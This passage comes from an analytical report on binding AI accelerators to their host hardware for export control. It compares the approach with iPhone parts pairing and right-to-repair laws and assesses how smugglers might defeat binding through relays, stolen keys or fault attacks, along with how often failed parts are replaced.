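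Locking accelerators to one maker's boards would also achieve less than locking EPYC processors, because NVIDIA supplies both the modules and the baseboards that many server makers use. A module that accepted any baseboard with NVIDIA's signed firmware would run in almost any server built for it, so the lock would block little besides the hobbyists' carrier boards.

A lock to the server maker's key would be stricter, since a module from a Dell server would not run in a Supermicro one. Sellers would probably respond by sorting their stock by brand, as sellers of used EPYC processors do. Alta had 27 Dell-locked processors left when it posted the listing. Matching hosts would not be scarce in China, since modules locked to Supermicro would run in any of the Supermicro servers allegedly smuggled there that take the same type of module.

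#### One key for each customer

ServeTheHome raised the complication that a company building the same board for several large cloud customers could sign each customer's firmware with a different key. A processor locked to one customer's key would then fail in another customer's identical board. This may be the most useful idea for accelerators. The scope of the lock depends on how widely the maker uses the key, so it can range from all of a maker's boards to a single one.

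With a customer-level lock, a technician could move accelerators among thousands of that customer's servers without re-pairing any of them. The lock need not obstruct any of the seven operations used earlier to compare partners, as long as new modules lock themselves at the first start and replacement boards arrive with the customer's key. A module stolen from the customer would not run elsewhere. Binding to a chip on one baseboard gives the same protection against theft but obstructs three of the seven operations.

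It would have three weaknesses:

- **Copying.** If the accelerator checked only signed firmware, as PSB does, a thief could copy the customer's firmware onto an identical baseboard. Unlike Dell's firmware on a Supermicro board, it would probably work. Each baseboard would therefore need its own private key and a certificate naming the customer.
- **Dishonest customers.** A customer that sells its own accelerators, as Company-1 allegedly did, can supply boards with the right key.
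- **Unused modules.** As with any accelerator that binds to the first partner it meets, the lock would not protect a module diverted before its first start. The manufacturer could set the lock at the factory, but would then have to keep a separate stock of modules for each customer.

A customer-level lock would therefore be a reasonable defence against theft from honest owners, but preventing diversion by the buyer, which accounts for most of the chips in the known cases, would require a different safeguard.

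#### Reading and releasing the lock

EPYC buyers suffered largely because they could not tell whether a processor was locked. IOActive could read the fuse settings with software, but only on a machine that had already started, and a locked processor does not start in the wrong board. A bound accelerator should therefore start far enough in any host to report its identity and what it is locked to, but not far enough to compute. Its attestation report would be a good place for this information, because it would be harder for a seller to falsify than a label.

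ServeTheHome's one-way release would also need changing. Letting owners unlock an EPYC without anyone's permission doesn't make other servers less secure, but a smuggler could use the same release on an accelerator. The accelerator would have to stay locked until it received a release message that named that particular chip and was signed by the manufacturer. A secure-boot specification from the Open Compute Project already includes requirements for changes of ownership.

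Anyone who obtained a maker's leaked or stolen signing key could sign firmware for any board and so defeat the lock on every processor tied to that maker. AMD's fuses include a field for the key's revision, which allows a maker to revoke an old signing key. An accelerator would need the same field from the start, with enough spare fuses for several revisions.

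## What did pairing phone parts achieve?

Apple ties parts to a single iPhone and can change the restrictions with a software update, whereas AMD's fuses tie a processor permanently to one maker's boards. Apple's practice, called parts pairing, began in 2013 with the fingerprint sensor of the iPhone 5s and later spread to other parts. Apple's *Longevity, by Design* (2024), a defence of the company's repair policies, describes pairing as using software to identify parts through a unique identifier. Phone owners, repairers and lawmakers have argued over it for years, and binding each accelerator to a single host would probably provoke the same arguments.

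### Secrets, calibration and origin

With the fingerprint sensor, pairing protects a channel that carries secrets. The sensor, Touch ID, sends its scans to the Secure Enclave, a protected processor inside the phone that compares them with the owner's enrolled fingerprint. Apple's *Biometric security* describes how a built-in sensor communicates with it:

1. At the factory, Apple gives the sensor and its Secure Enclave a shared random key, which is different for every pair.
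2. Each side contributes a new random key, protected by the shared one, and together they establish a session key.
3. The sensor encrypts its scans with the session key. The phone's main processor passes them on but cannot read them.

A sensor from another iPhone has the wrong shared key, so it cannot set up a session. The Face ID sensor works a little differently. It signs its infrared images and depth maps before sending them to the Secure Enclave, and it projects a dot pattern specific to the device. Without these protections, someone with a substitute sensor might feed the phone a recording of the owner's face.

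Screens don't carry secrets of this kind, but they vary slightly in manufacture, so Apple calibrates each one with the phone's light sensor and keeps the data on its servers. After a repair, the phone downloads the new screen's data. Without it, the phone cannot interpret the light sensor properly, which affects automatic brightness and True Tone, a feature that adapts the screen's colours to the light in the room. Apple had no calibration data for other makers' screens and turned True Tone off when an owner fitted one.

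Pairing a battery mainly establishes its origin. Apple did not show the capacity or charge cycle count of other makers' batteries because it could not verify the figures. It had found used batteries on sale as new, with altered readings.

Swapping cameras caused more trouble. In 2020 the repair company iFixit moved cameras between iPhone 12s. The moved cameras seemed to work at first, but then would not switch to the ultrawide lens and sometimes stopped responding, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 12 Camera Repairs Require Apple's Proprietary System Configuration Tool* (2020).

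| Part | Main purpose of pairing | What an owner could lose after an unapproved swap |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint or face sensor | Protecting a secret channel | Unlocking and paying by fingerprint or face |
| Screen | Calibration | True Tone, accurate automatic brightness |
| Battery | Checking origin | Capacity and charge-cycle readings |
| Rear camera | Calibration | On the iPhone 12, the ultrawide lens and some camera modes |
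| Logic board (the main circuit board) | Identifying the phone itself | Some features, such as Apple Pay |

In most of these cases the owner still had a working phone. Repairers also found a general way around the check. They moved the small component that carried the original part's identity onto the replacement, so the phone still recognised it. This works only if a technician can separate that component from the rest of the part. With an AI accelerator, a technician could remove a security chip from the baseboard, but could not separate a key stored inside the processor package.

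### Used parts after 2024

Apple (2024) announced in April that it would start accepting used genuine parts in selected iPhones later that year. The phone would calibrate parts after installation, and customers would no longer have to give its serial number when ordering most new parts. Future iPhones would support used fingerprint and face sensors. In June, Apple added that owners would be able to turn on True Tone with other makers' screens and see battery readings, with a warning that Apple had not verified them.

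In the same announcement, Apple extended Activation Lock to iPhone parts. The feature already stopped people from reactivating a lost or stolen iPhone without its owner's account details. With this change, if a phone under repair detects that a supported part came from another iPhone with Activation Lock or Lost Mode switched on, it restricts calibration of that part.

By October 2026, owners of an iPhone 15 or later could reuse parts from another phone of the same model, according to Apple's *Use Repair Assistant to finish an iPhone or iPad repair*. Repair Assistant, a program in the phone's settings, installs the calibration data. It requires the latest operating system version and a Wi-Fi connection, so calibration still depends on Apple's servers even though it happens on the phone. According to Apple's *About iPhone Parts and Service History*, the phone then labels the part "Genuine",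 "Used", "Unknown" or, for a logic board from another phone, "Unverified".

Leaving a repair unfinished usually has mild consequences. A camera might perform less well, for example, though fingerprint and face sensors won't unlock the phone until calibration is complete. Apple's repair manual *iPhone 17 Pro Camera* only recommends running Repair Assistant after a camera replacement, but the iPhone 18 Pro's camera does not work until the owner finishes the repair or restores the phone. Apple has therefore relaxed pairing for used parts while becoming stricter, for at least this camera, about skipping the procedure.

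Early results with used parts were uneven. Two iFixit employees swapped parts between iPhone 15s running iOS 18, which introduced Repair Assistant. One phone kept restarting until its original logic board was put back, while the other tester had a mostly good experience. iPad Rehab's *iOS 18 and the Ongoing Battle with Parts Pairing* describes a genuine face-sensor component that an older phone rejected both before and after the update. This is consistent with what Apple announced, since it promised support for used biometric sensors only in later models. The owner's remaining option was to have a skilled technician clean the corrosion off the original component.

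### Effects on theft and repair costs

Apple says it designed Activation Lock to limit theft and extended it to parts to deter thieves from taking phones apart. But neither its April announcement nor *Longevity, by Design* gives theft figures from before and after the change. There is little evidence that parts pairing reduces theft beyond a plausible argument about resale value.

The argument depends on how much value a stolen part loses. A stolen screen that Apple declines to calibrate still shows a picture, so someone may buy it at a discount. A stolen iPhone 18 Pro camera may be nearly worthless as a camera if the buyer cannot complete the repair. A useful study would compare the prices of locked phones before and after the parts lock arrived, for models with and without it. Lower prices would not by themselves show that thefts fell, because thieves can also change their methods, for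 example by forcing owners to unlock their phones.

The parts lock also affects people who never stole anything. The refurbisher John Bumstead, quoted by PhoneArena, objects that it makes every component of a locked phone useless for repairs, even though unlocked used parts are scarce. A buyer can unknowingly end up with a locked part. The buyer then can't trade in the phone, and Apple's warranty doesn't cover the part.

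There is little direct evidence on repair costs either. Apple expects used parts to make repairs cheaper and says storing calibration data on its servers already does, but it does not compare repair prices with and without pairing. Its most concrete saving, more than 60% on back-glass repairs, came from a chassis redesign. Out-of-warranty repair rates fell by 38% between 2015 and 2022, which Apple attributes to better quality and reliability.

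Pairing clearly did not end independent repair. Apple performs less than a third of out-of-warranty iPhone repairs, and most such repairs use parts from other manufacturers. These figures exclude owners who gave up on a repair or accepted a missing function.

### Security and the repairers' reply

Apple's security case is strongest for the fingerprint and face sensors. Apple argues that a malicious replacement could expose the owner's data, and cites a 2023 study in which researchers used external hardware to bypass three popular fingerprint sensors on PCs. If anyone could replace a sensor without authentication, it would be an obvious target for someone who had briefly taken the phone. Apple also argues that an unapproved face sensor could interfere with the safeguards on its lasers.

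Apple's safety argument about batteries supports warning owners rather than disabling features. In a study by the testing company UL Solutions, 88% of third-party phone batteries caught fire or exploded in at least one test. Apple still lets owners use such batteries and only displays a notice. If a notice is enough for a part that can catch fire, safety can hardly justify turning off a screen's colour adjustment.

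Apple maintained in 2024 that biometric sensors were the only third-party parts it disabled. iFixit replied that Apple also disabled functions of displays and batteries by removing True Tone and battery readings. Apple largely conceded the practical point by promising to restore both, although it attributed the earlier limits to a lack of reliable data. Consumer Reports' *Washington Governor signs key digital right to repair bill into law* also objects that manufacturers can use pairing to make customers doubt whether an independent repair worked.

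A phone's owner benefits from a secure fingerprint channel. Binding an accelerator also gives its owner some protection from theft, but an export-control check treats that owner as a possible adversary. Accelerator owners would therefore be harder to persuade than phone owners to put up with false alarms and delayed repairs.

### Repair laws and servers

Oregon was the first American state to restrict parts pairing. Its law, SB 1596, was signed on 28 March 2024, according to Reinhart's *Oregon Passes Right to Repair Law*. Colorado and Washington followed. Under Oregon's law, a manufacturer may not use pairing to block a working replacement part, reduce a device's performance, or show misleading warnings that the owner cannot immediately dismiss (Oregon Legislature, *SB 1596 A Staff Measure Summary*). From July 2027, Oregon's attorney general can sue over violations.

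The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024) contains nearly the same list. It lets manufacturers pair stand-alone biometric parts used for authentication, unless they are built into commonly replaced parts such as screens. It also allows pairing that only records and displays a device's repairs. Washington has a similar biometric exception, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report*.

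European Union rules for smartphones, which have applied since June 2025, instead allow serialised parts but require manufacturers to give professional repairers the software needed to make a replacement work fully. A separate 2024 EU directive restricts hardware and software techniques that impede repair.

| Law | What the pairing rule covers | Does it reach data-centre servers? |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Consumer electronic equipment made and sold after 1 January 2025 | Probably not |
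| Colorado | Digital electronic equipment first made, and sold or used in the state, after 1 January 2026 | Apparently yes |
| Washington | Digital electronic products first made, and first sold or used in the state, after 1 January 2026 | Unclear |
| EU directive | Listed goods bought by consumers, including phones and servers | Generally not, since businesses buy them |

Colorado's act seems the most likely to cover servers. It applies to any hardware product that depends on digital electronics to function as intended. It exempts medical devices, industrial equipment, power-distribution equipment and game consoles, among other things, but not servers or data centres. A manufacturer might argue that a large AI server is industrial equipment, but that reading would be strained because the act lists industrial equipment alongside construction and mining equipment.

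SB26-090, a 2026 bill to change the law, also suggests that the law covers servers. The bill would have exempted information technology equipment intended for critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would seriously harm national security, the economy or public health. The Colorado Sun noted that such equipment includes servers and routers. IBM and Cisco supported the exemption, according to KUNC (2026), and one legislator warned that adversaries could use repair information to reverse-engineer critical systems.

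Opponents thought the exemption far too broad. Consumer Reports (2026) pointed out that data centres and public bodies buy laptops, servers and network equipment that consumers also buy. It also argued that limiting repairs could make critical infrastructure less resilient. iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole in the Nation’s Strongest* said that on-site technicians should be able to repair servers, and that manufacturers should justify each safeguard individually.

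Colorado's Senate passed the bill by 22 votes to 13 on 16 April, but a House committee rejected it 7–4 on 27 April (Colorado General Assembly, *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair*, 2026). Colorado's law therefore still has no general exemption for critical infrastructure equipment. Minnesota's repair law also covers data-centre equipment but excludes critical infrastructure, according to Ubergizmo (2024). Minnesota is not one of the three states that ban pairing.

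#### Would Colorado's ban apply to binding?

Colorado defines parts pairing as using software to identify component parts through a unique identifier. Unit-level binding seems to fit this definition, because the accelerator's firmware is software and the partner's public key is a unique identifier. If a technician replaced a broken baseboard and the accelerators would not run with the new one, the manufacturer would be preventing a functional replacement part from working. Maker-level binding might fall outside the definition, because a check for one manufacturer's signature doesn't have to identify an individual part.

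A binding scheme that only reported a mismatch would be more likely to be legal, because the act allows pairing that records repairs. A scheme that let every owner re-pair a chip without the manufacturer's approval might also be more likely to be legal, but smugglers could then re-pair chips too.

The act's exceptions for theft and federal law would give a manufacturer limited help. It could refuse to supply tools that override anti-theft measures, but only if the owner set those measures. It could also refuse to supply parts or tools if doing so would violate federal law. Neither exception lifts the ban on pairing. If Congress required binding, the federal requirement would override a conflicting state ban. The Chip Security Act, as drafted, does not require binding, so a manufacturer that added it voluntarily would be exposed to liability under the state ban.

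Colorado's pairing ban covers only products first made after 1 January 2026. iFixit described the bans in Colorado and Oregon as reaching back to devices made in 2021, but in Colorado's act that date applies to the duty to supply parts, tools and documentation. The B200 is too old for the ban, but a new accelerator designed with binding would be recent enough. The iPhone 18 Pro also appears to be recent enough, so its camera restriction could test the law.

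It is uncertain how courts will interpret these provisions. Bode (2026) reported the first lawsuits under Colorado's law in September, against Toast, Owl Labs and Blackmagic Design. The suits concern access to parts, tools and manuals for products such as payment terminals and cameras, so they may not lead to a ruling on the pairing ban.

Other states restrict manufacturers less. A Texas law that took effect in September 2026 lets them require remote authorisation or an internet connection before a part works, according to Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026). Such a requirement resembles a re-pairing procedure controlled by the manufacturer, which Colorado's ban might forbid.

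### The direction of the check

In a phone, the host checks the part. If an iPhone does not recognise a camera, it limits what the camera can do. This can work against thieves because a stolen iPhone camera is of little use except in another iPhone. Apple writes the software for every iPhone, so a thief cannot easily find one that skips the check.

The buyer of a diverted accelerator controls the server and its software. For export control, the accelerator itself therefore has to refuse to run in a server it wasn't paired with.

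Touch ID comes closer to what export control would need. The sensor and the Secure Enclave both hold the shared key, so in principle either could detect that the other had been replaced. But Apple designed the pairing to protect the phone from a fake sensor, and had no need to stop the sensor from working in a host someone else built.

Host-side checks could still help against ordinary theft. Data-centre operators could have their servers reject accelerators on a shared list of stolen ones, much as iPhones restrict parts from locked phones. This would shrink the market for stolen accelerators among honest buyers. The accelerator would need no changes, only a reliable identity such as the one in its attestation report. The checks would not stop a workshop in Shenzhen, which has no reason to consult the list.

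Activation Lock also relies on the victim of a theft to keep the part locked, because the owner's account details can release it. This makes sense when the thief and the owner are different people. In the Supermicro-linked case, however, the company that bought the servers was allegedly part of the diversion. A buyer like that would unlock the accelerators before shipping them, so for export control, someone other than the buyer would have to control the unlocking.

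## How could a determined owner defeat the binding?

To run a bound accelerator elsewhere, its owner could move the host system with it, relay messages to a host left behind, imitate the host with a stolen key, or use a fault in the firmware or hardware to disable the check. The owner also has plenty of time alone with the machine to try these attacks.

How much protection a chip needs depends partly on whether its owner fears discovery. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish covert attackers, who will spend heavily but want to avoid detection, from open attackers, who do not mind being detected. A cloud company that expects inspections is a covert attacker at most, while a Shenzhen workshop with smuggled modules is an open one and can ruin a few of them as it learns how to defeat the binding.

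Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, but need not prevent it. That suits a treaty under which inspectors can return to the same machines, but it does little against smuggling, because inspectors are unlikely to see a smuggled chip again.

### Taking the partner along

The easiest way to defeat the binding is to move the accelerator together with the component it is bound to, which requires no technical skill. If that component is a security chip on the baseboard, a smuggler can ship the whole baseboard and the check will pass.

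Binding accelerators to a cheap partner does little to deter smuggling, because a smuggler can buy the partner and ship it too. Suppose the baseboard that carries the partner for eight H100s costs $2,000 to buy and ship. That adds $250 per accelerator, less than 1% of the roughly $30,000 that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives as the price of an H100. The actual deterrent is even smaller, because the buyer needs a baseboard anyway.

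An owner could sell an accelerator together with the hardware it is paired with, even if that hardware is expensive. A server's main processor can cost thousands of dollars, but the buyer can use it too. The paired hardware would stay behind only if the seller could not hand it over or could not do without it, as when the accelerator is paired with most of a large cluster. Even then, the owner could falsely report a failed part to get a new pairing.

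### Relaying challenges to a partner left behind

In a relay, the owner leaves the partner where it is and forwards the accelerator's challenges to it over a network, and the partner signs them as usual. A 128-bit nonce and an elliptic-curve signature total 80 bytes, so a slow internet connection could carry the exchanges for thousands of accelerators. The owner has to keep the partner powered and connected, because the accelerators stop when fresh signatures stop arriving.

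Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, described the underlying problem for ordinary computers. Many contain a TPM, a security chip that can sign a report of the software the computer is running. A user can confirm that a genuine TPM signed the report, but not that this TPM is inside the computer they are using. In what Parno called a cuckoo attack, malware on the user's computer could forward the request to a TPM in a machine the attacker controls and return a clean report about that machine.

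To find the faulty step, Parno wrote the user's reasoning out in formal logic. One rule was that a computer contains a certain TPM if it reports that it does. Under a cuckoo attack, this rule produces a contradiction. The attacker's TPM counts as trustworthy because it is supposedly in the user's well-guarded computer, and as untrustworthy because it is in the attacker's machine. Parno concluded that instead of relying on the computer's report, the user needs either a direct hardware connection to the TPM or a trustworthy person who can vouch for which TPM is in which computer.

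The manufacturer signs a record pairing the accelerator with a particular security chip, so any other chip would fail the check. But the record only shows where the paired chip was at enrolment, and a fresh signature only shows that the chip responded. Neither shows where the chip is now. A direct wire to the chip doesn't solve this problem. Parno assumed that users could protect their own computers, whereas here the person with access to the wire is the one who wants to cheat.

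### Measuring the distance

The accelerator could instead time the partner's answers. Light takes about 10 microseconds to travel a kilometre and back through optical fibre, so a 2-microsecond limit would keep the partner within about 200 metres. If the owner used a radio link, where signals travel at nearly the full speed of light, the limit would allow about 300 metres. Either distance would keep the pair on roughly one data-centre site.

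Firmware makes such a limit hard to meet. The TPMs that Parno considered took half a second or more to produce a signature, long enough for light to circle the Earth about four times. Newer chips can be much faster, but their response times still vary, and the accelerator has to accept the slowest legitimate response. If legitimate responses take between 500 and 600 microseconds, the limit must be at least 600. When the partner responds in 500, a relay could use the other 100 microseconds to reach it over fibre from 10 kilometres away. An owner who could make the partner run faster than normal could relay over a longer distance.

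Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, a paper from a 1993 conference, found a way to keep slow calculations out of the timed part. Applied to binding, it would work like this:

1. The partner picks a series of random bits and sends the accelerator a cryptographic commitment to them, which prevents it from changing them later.
2. The accelerator sends one random bit. The partner combines it with the first of its own bits and returns the result at once. The accelerator times the reply, and the two repeat this for each remaining bit.
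3. The partner reveals its bits and signs a record of the whole exchange. This step can take as long as it likes.

A relay to a distant partner cannot fetch each reply before the deadline, so it has to guess, with a 50% chance of being right each time. The chance of guessing 20 replies in a row correctly is about one in a million.

The timed step needs only a single logical operation, but each end needs a dedicated circuit to perform it, and the two circuits must be directly connected. Passing each bit through ordinary firmware would bring back the delays. The accelerator would also need a clock that the owner cannot slow down, or a late answer could appear to be on time.

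Export control may not need a limit as tight as 2 microseconds. Singapore and Shenzhen are about 2,600 kilometres apart, so a relay between them over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. A limit of 10 milliseconds would block that relay and leave ample time for firmware to produce a signature. It would not block a relay between Hanoi and Nanning, in southern China, because the two cities are only about 330 kilometres apart.

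### Making the partner carry the work

Another approach is to send so much data through the partner that relaying it becomes impractical. Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. They intend it to monitor what an accelerator does, but a binding partner could occupy the same position.

The amount of data to relay depends on where the partner is. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 128 gigabytes per second over the ordinary host connection, 900 over the fast links to other accelerators, and 3,000 between the processor and its memory. Relaying this traffic at full speed for one accelerator would take two, nine or thirty network links, respectively, of 800 gigabits per second each, the fastest they mention.

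However, a relay only has to carry the data that the owner's job requires. Answering text requests can take as little as tens of kilobytes per second, so a partner on the host connection would be easy to relay for that work. Memory traffic is much harder to reduce, but the memory is inside the package and moves with the accelerator. That leaves the fast links, where the baseboard's switch chips could serve as partners. A model spread over eight accelerators would keep those links busy, but a model that fits on one accelerator might hardly use them. Designers could route part of every calculation through the switch anyway, but this would slow the accelerator down.

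The partner would also have to change the data in a way that no substitute could, for instance by decrypting it with a secret key. Otherwise the owner could replace the partner with an ordinary switch. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a component on the main data path must meet demanding performance requirements and may need an upgrade when accelerators get faster.

### Tags that stay on their objects

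Arms-control inspectors face a related problem when they put a unique tag on each declared missile or container to recognise it later. The tag is useless if the owner can move it to another object, as the Supermicro-linked group allegedly did with serial-number stickers and a hair dryer. Parno raises the same objection to a barcode on a computer's case, which an attacker at a public kiosk could cover or replace. Inspectors therefore prefer tags that break on removal, or features of the object itself, such as the fine texture of its surface. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring, but note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals.

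A security chip on a baseboard is a poor tag because a technician can move it to another board, much as phone repairers move the component that identifies an original part. The electrical fingerprint of the board's own wiring is harder to transfer, provided that it differs measurably between boards of the same model. It also resists relay attacks, because the accelerator measures the wiring itself and there is no message to forward.

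The partner a chip is bound to is useful against smuggling only if it stays behind when the chip is moved, whereas a good arms-control tag stays with its object.

### Imitating the partner with a stolen key

Parno points out that cutting a computer off from the network does not stop a cuckoo attack, because an attacker who has extracted a TPM's private key can give the malware a copy. Distance limits do not protect binding for a similar reason, since a counterfeit partner with the right key can sit beside the accelerator and answer as quickly as the original.

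The main defence is to make the key hard to extract. The TPM specification that Parno examined protects keys against software attacks but does not guarantee protection against a determined attack on the hardware. Keys in accelerators may not be much safer. The H100 has a private key, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well NVIDIA has secured that key.

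Stronger protection is available for small devices. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard for cryptographic hardware. They found no public reports of these products being broken, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. They think states could probably defeat even the best enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

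One argument for keeping the secret in the partner is that a small security chip produces very little heat, so it is easier to seal than an accelerator, whose enclosure has to let up to 1,200 watts of heat escape. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also favours separate security hardware, because tightening the security of an AI chip can mean delaying or changing the whole chip.

#### Fingerprints instead of keys

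If the partner is another accelerator, a physical fingerprint might identify it without a key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, had a GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. Each challenge includes a new seed that changes the race, so the owner cannot reuse a recorded answer.

Tee and Happel tested 24 H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time. They have not yet shown that the fingerprint survives transport, ageing or temperature changes. They also have not shown that an attacker cannot simulate a chip well enough to predict its responses.

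The method is also slow, at about 2.9 seconds per run. A 1% variation in that time would mask the delay added by 2,900 kilometres of fibre. Nobody can calculate the correct answer, so someone has to record it in advance for every seed. Recording enough seeds for one check a day over five years, with eight runs per seed as in the experiment, would take nearly 12 hours for each chip.

Fingerprints are less effective against relays in binding schemes than in location checks. In a location check, a smuggled chip might forward its challenges to a decoy in an approved country. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) argues that a fingerprint prevents this because the decoy cannot reproduce the smuggled chip's timing pattern. In a binding scheme, however, the relay forwards the challenges to the genuine partner, which returns its genuine fingerprint.

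### Switching off the check

The owner might also attack the accelerator's own check. A firmware bug may let them skip it, or a physical attack may disrupt the circuit that runs it. Petrie and Aarne note that secure boot does not fully prevent this. On a chip without countermeasures, disturbing the power supply can make the signature check pass when it should fail. To defend against this, designers can repeat important steps and compare the results, vary the timing of those steps, or add circuits that detect the disturbance.

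Petrie would spread the check across the whole chip. Thousands of small blocks would each run their own check and control a simple but necessary operation, such as routing data. An attacker normally needs to succeed only once, but here would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the calculations around them, then do it again on the next chip. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari contrasts this with a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure.

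Petrie designed the blocks for licences that can last for days, and adapting them to binding would give the partner much more work. If the partner needed a millisecond per signature, answering 10,000 blocks one by one would take ten seconds, so it would have to sign the nonces in batches. The extra blocks would not help against a relay or a stolen partner key, because every block would accept the answer. They also would not help if they all had the same logical flaw.

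Once a flaw is public, the manufacturer can fix it in new firmware, but binding alone would not make a smuggler install the update, so the flaw would remain on every accelerator already diverted. Even with the security module that CNAS proposes, an offline chip cannot detect that a newer release exists. Another mechanism, such as an expiring licence, has to force the chip to connect.

### One chip at a time or all at once

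The cost of developing an attack may matter less to a smuggler than the cost of repeating it on each accelerator. Let *F* be the one-off development cost, *c* the further cost per accelerator, and *V* the value gained by making one accelerator work. Attacking *n* accelerators pays if *n*(*V* − *c*) is greater than *F*. If *c* is greater than *V*, the attack doesn't pay, however many accelerators the smuggler has.

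The costs in this table are invented, but they show the pattern. The last three columns give the average cost per accelerator for a smuggler who has 80, 800 or 80,000 of them.

| Attack | One-off cost | Repeated cost | 80 | 800 | 80,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flaw in firmware that all chips share | $10 million | Almost nothing | $125,000 | $12,500 | $125 |
| Key extraction from each baseboard's partner | $1 million | $20,000 per board of eight | $15,000 | $3,750 | $2,513 |
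| Physical alteration of each accelerator | $10 million | $40,000 per chip | $165,000 | $52,500 | $40,125 |

If a working accelerator is worth $30,000, exploiting the firmware flaw becomes profitable at the 334th chip, and at the scale of the Supermicro-linked case it costs almost nothing per chip. Altering each accelerator is never profitable. Even a small smuggler can afford to extract keys, because each key unlocks eight accelerators. With maker-level binding, a stolen signing key would make the attack as cheap to repeat as the firmware exploit.

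A government might pay more than the market price for chips it cannot otherwise get. Petrie considers a secret project with a budget of $1 billion, and aims to protect batches of 10,000 chips or more. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips, over three times the price of an H100. A defence that makes smuggling unprofitable may therefore not stop a government.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design, for example by putting key parts of the chip in reconfigurable circuits, so that one attack defeats the binding on only a fraction of chips. They also expect makers to correct known flaws in each new generation, which would force attackers to start again every two or three years, though older chips would remain vulnerable.

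### Compromised members of a set

When accelerators act as one another's partners, an attacker may need to break only a few of them. O'Gara and colleagues make this point about fixed sets, where a few compromised chips could pass the combined gradients from one set to another. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar weakness in their protocol for encrypted clusters. Each member encrypts everything it sends with a single session key, so one compromised recipient can read that member's messages to others, or forge them. Occasionally signing messages with the sender's private key would limit the forgery.

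Stolen keys also weaken the quorum rule, which requires *k* of a set's *n* members to be present. With five of eight required, the set normally cannot form two working groups. But if the owner copies the keys of two members, those two can appear to be in both places. The other six can then split into two groups of three, and each group counts five members. In general, splitting a set requires 2*k* − *n* copied keys:

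| Members required (*k* of 8) | Failures the set tolerates | Copied keys needed to split it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 |

Each additional member required means that the attacker must extract two more keys and the honest owner can tolerate one fewer failure. Requiring six of eight members looks like a reasonable compromise if keys are difficult to extract. If extraction is easy, no threshold helps much, because the owner can copy all the keys.

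### AI-assisted attacks and machine-checked proofs

By 2026, AI models could find exploitable flaws in software and write machine-checked proofs that software is free of certain flaws. AI lowers the attacker's one-off cost of finding a mistake in shared firmware. If that cost fell from $10 million to $100,000 in the example above, the attack would become profitable at the fourth chip instead of the 334th. AI can also help with physical attacks. O'Gara and colleagues note that newer methods use machine learning to defeat established protections against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a chip's power use.

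The manufacturer can use the same tools first, and has the advantage of the source code and design files. But it has to find the serious flaws before the chips leave its control, while an attacker can keep searching with better models for as long as the chips are worth using. Smugglers will never update the firmware, so relying on testing alone is risky.

A proof can cover every possible input, including those no tester has tried. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. A small checking program rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois expects AI to make verification faster and cheaper, so that security could rest on proofs instead of on patching one flaw after another. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA appears to have already formally verified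 security logic on the small control processors inside its GPUs.

A binding check is a good candidate for formal proof because it is small and its main rule is easy to state. The maker could try to prove that the accelerator never computes unless, within the last minute, it has received its partner's valid signature on a nonce it generated itself. A proof would rule out firmware mistakes that break this rule, but not a relay or a stolen key, since both satisfy the rule by producing valid signatures. It also assumes that the circuits behave as designed, and disturbing the power supply can make them misbehave.

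Verified firmware would help most against firmware exploits, the easiest attacks to repeat, and would push smugglers towards extracting keys or altering chips one at a time. The code that runs first at start-up most urgently needs a proof of correctness, because makers often store it in permanent memory, where updates can't fix it.

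## How would failed parts be replaced?

Parts fail, so a binding scheme needs a procedure for pairing chips and hosts again after a replacement, one that honest owners can use routinely but dishonest owners can't exploit. Owners would need it less often than failure statistics suggest, because a restart resolves many of the failures that interrupt AI training, without a new part.

### Failures and replacements

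Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 accelerators, and attributes 58.7% of them to GPU problems. At that rate, GPU problems would cause about 10 interruptions a year per 100 accelerators.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a later Meta job with about 32,000 accelerators had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Faults in the accelerators' memory, processors and cooling contacts caused nearly a third of these. With eight accelerators per server, those faults caused about 3.3 interruptions a year per 100 accelerators. Another 18% of interruptions came from devices connected by PCIe, including both accelerators and storage drives. Counting all of those as accelerator faults raises the rate to 5.2.

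These rates overstate replacements, partly because one bad part can cause several interruptions. In the later Meta job, engineers traced 37 interruptions with corrupted results to seven servers. Many other failures leave the hardware usable. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting training on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs.

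Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on newer hardware, a cluster of 504 B200s. Ten of the failures produced an NVIDIA error code. For those ten, NVIDIA's recommended first step was to restart the job in two cases, reset the accelerator in six and reboot the server in two, but never to replace a part.

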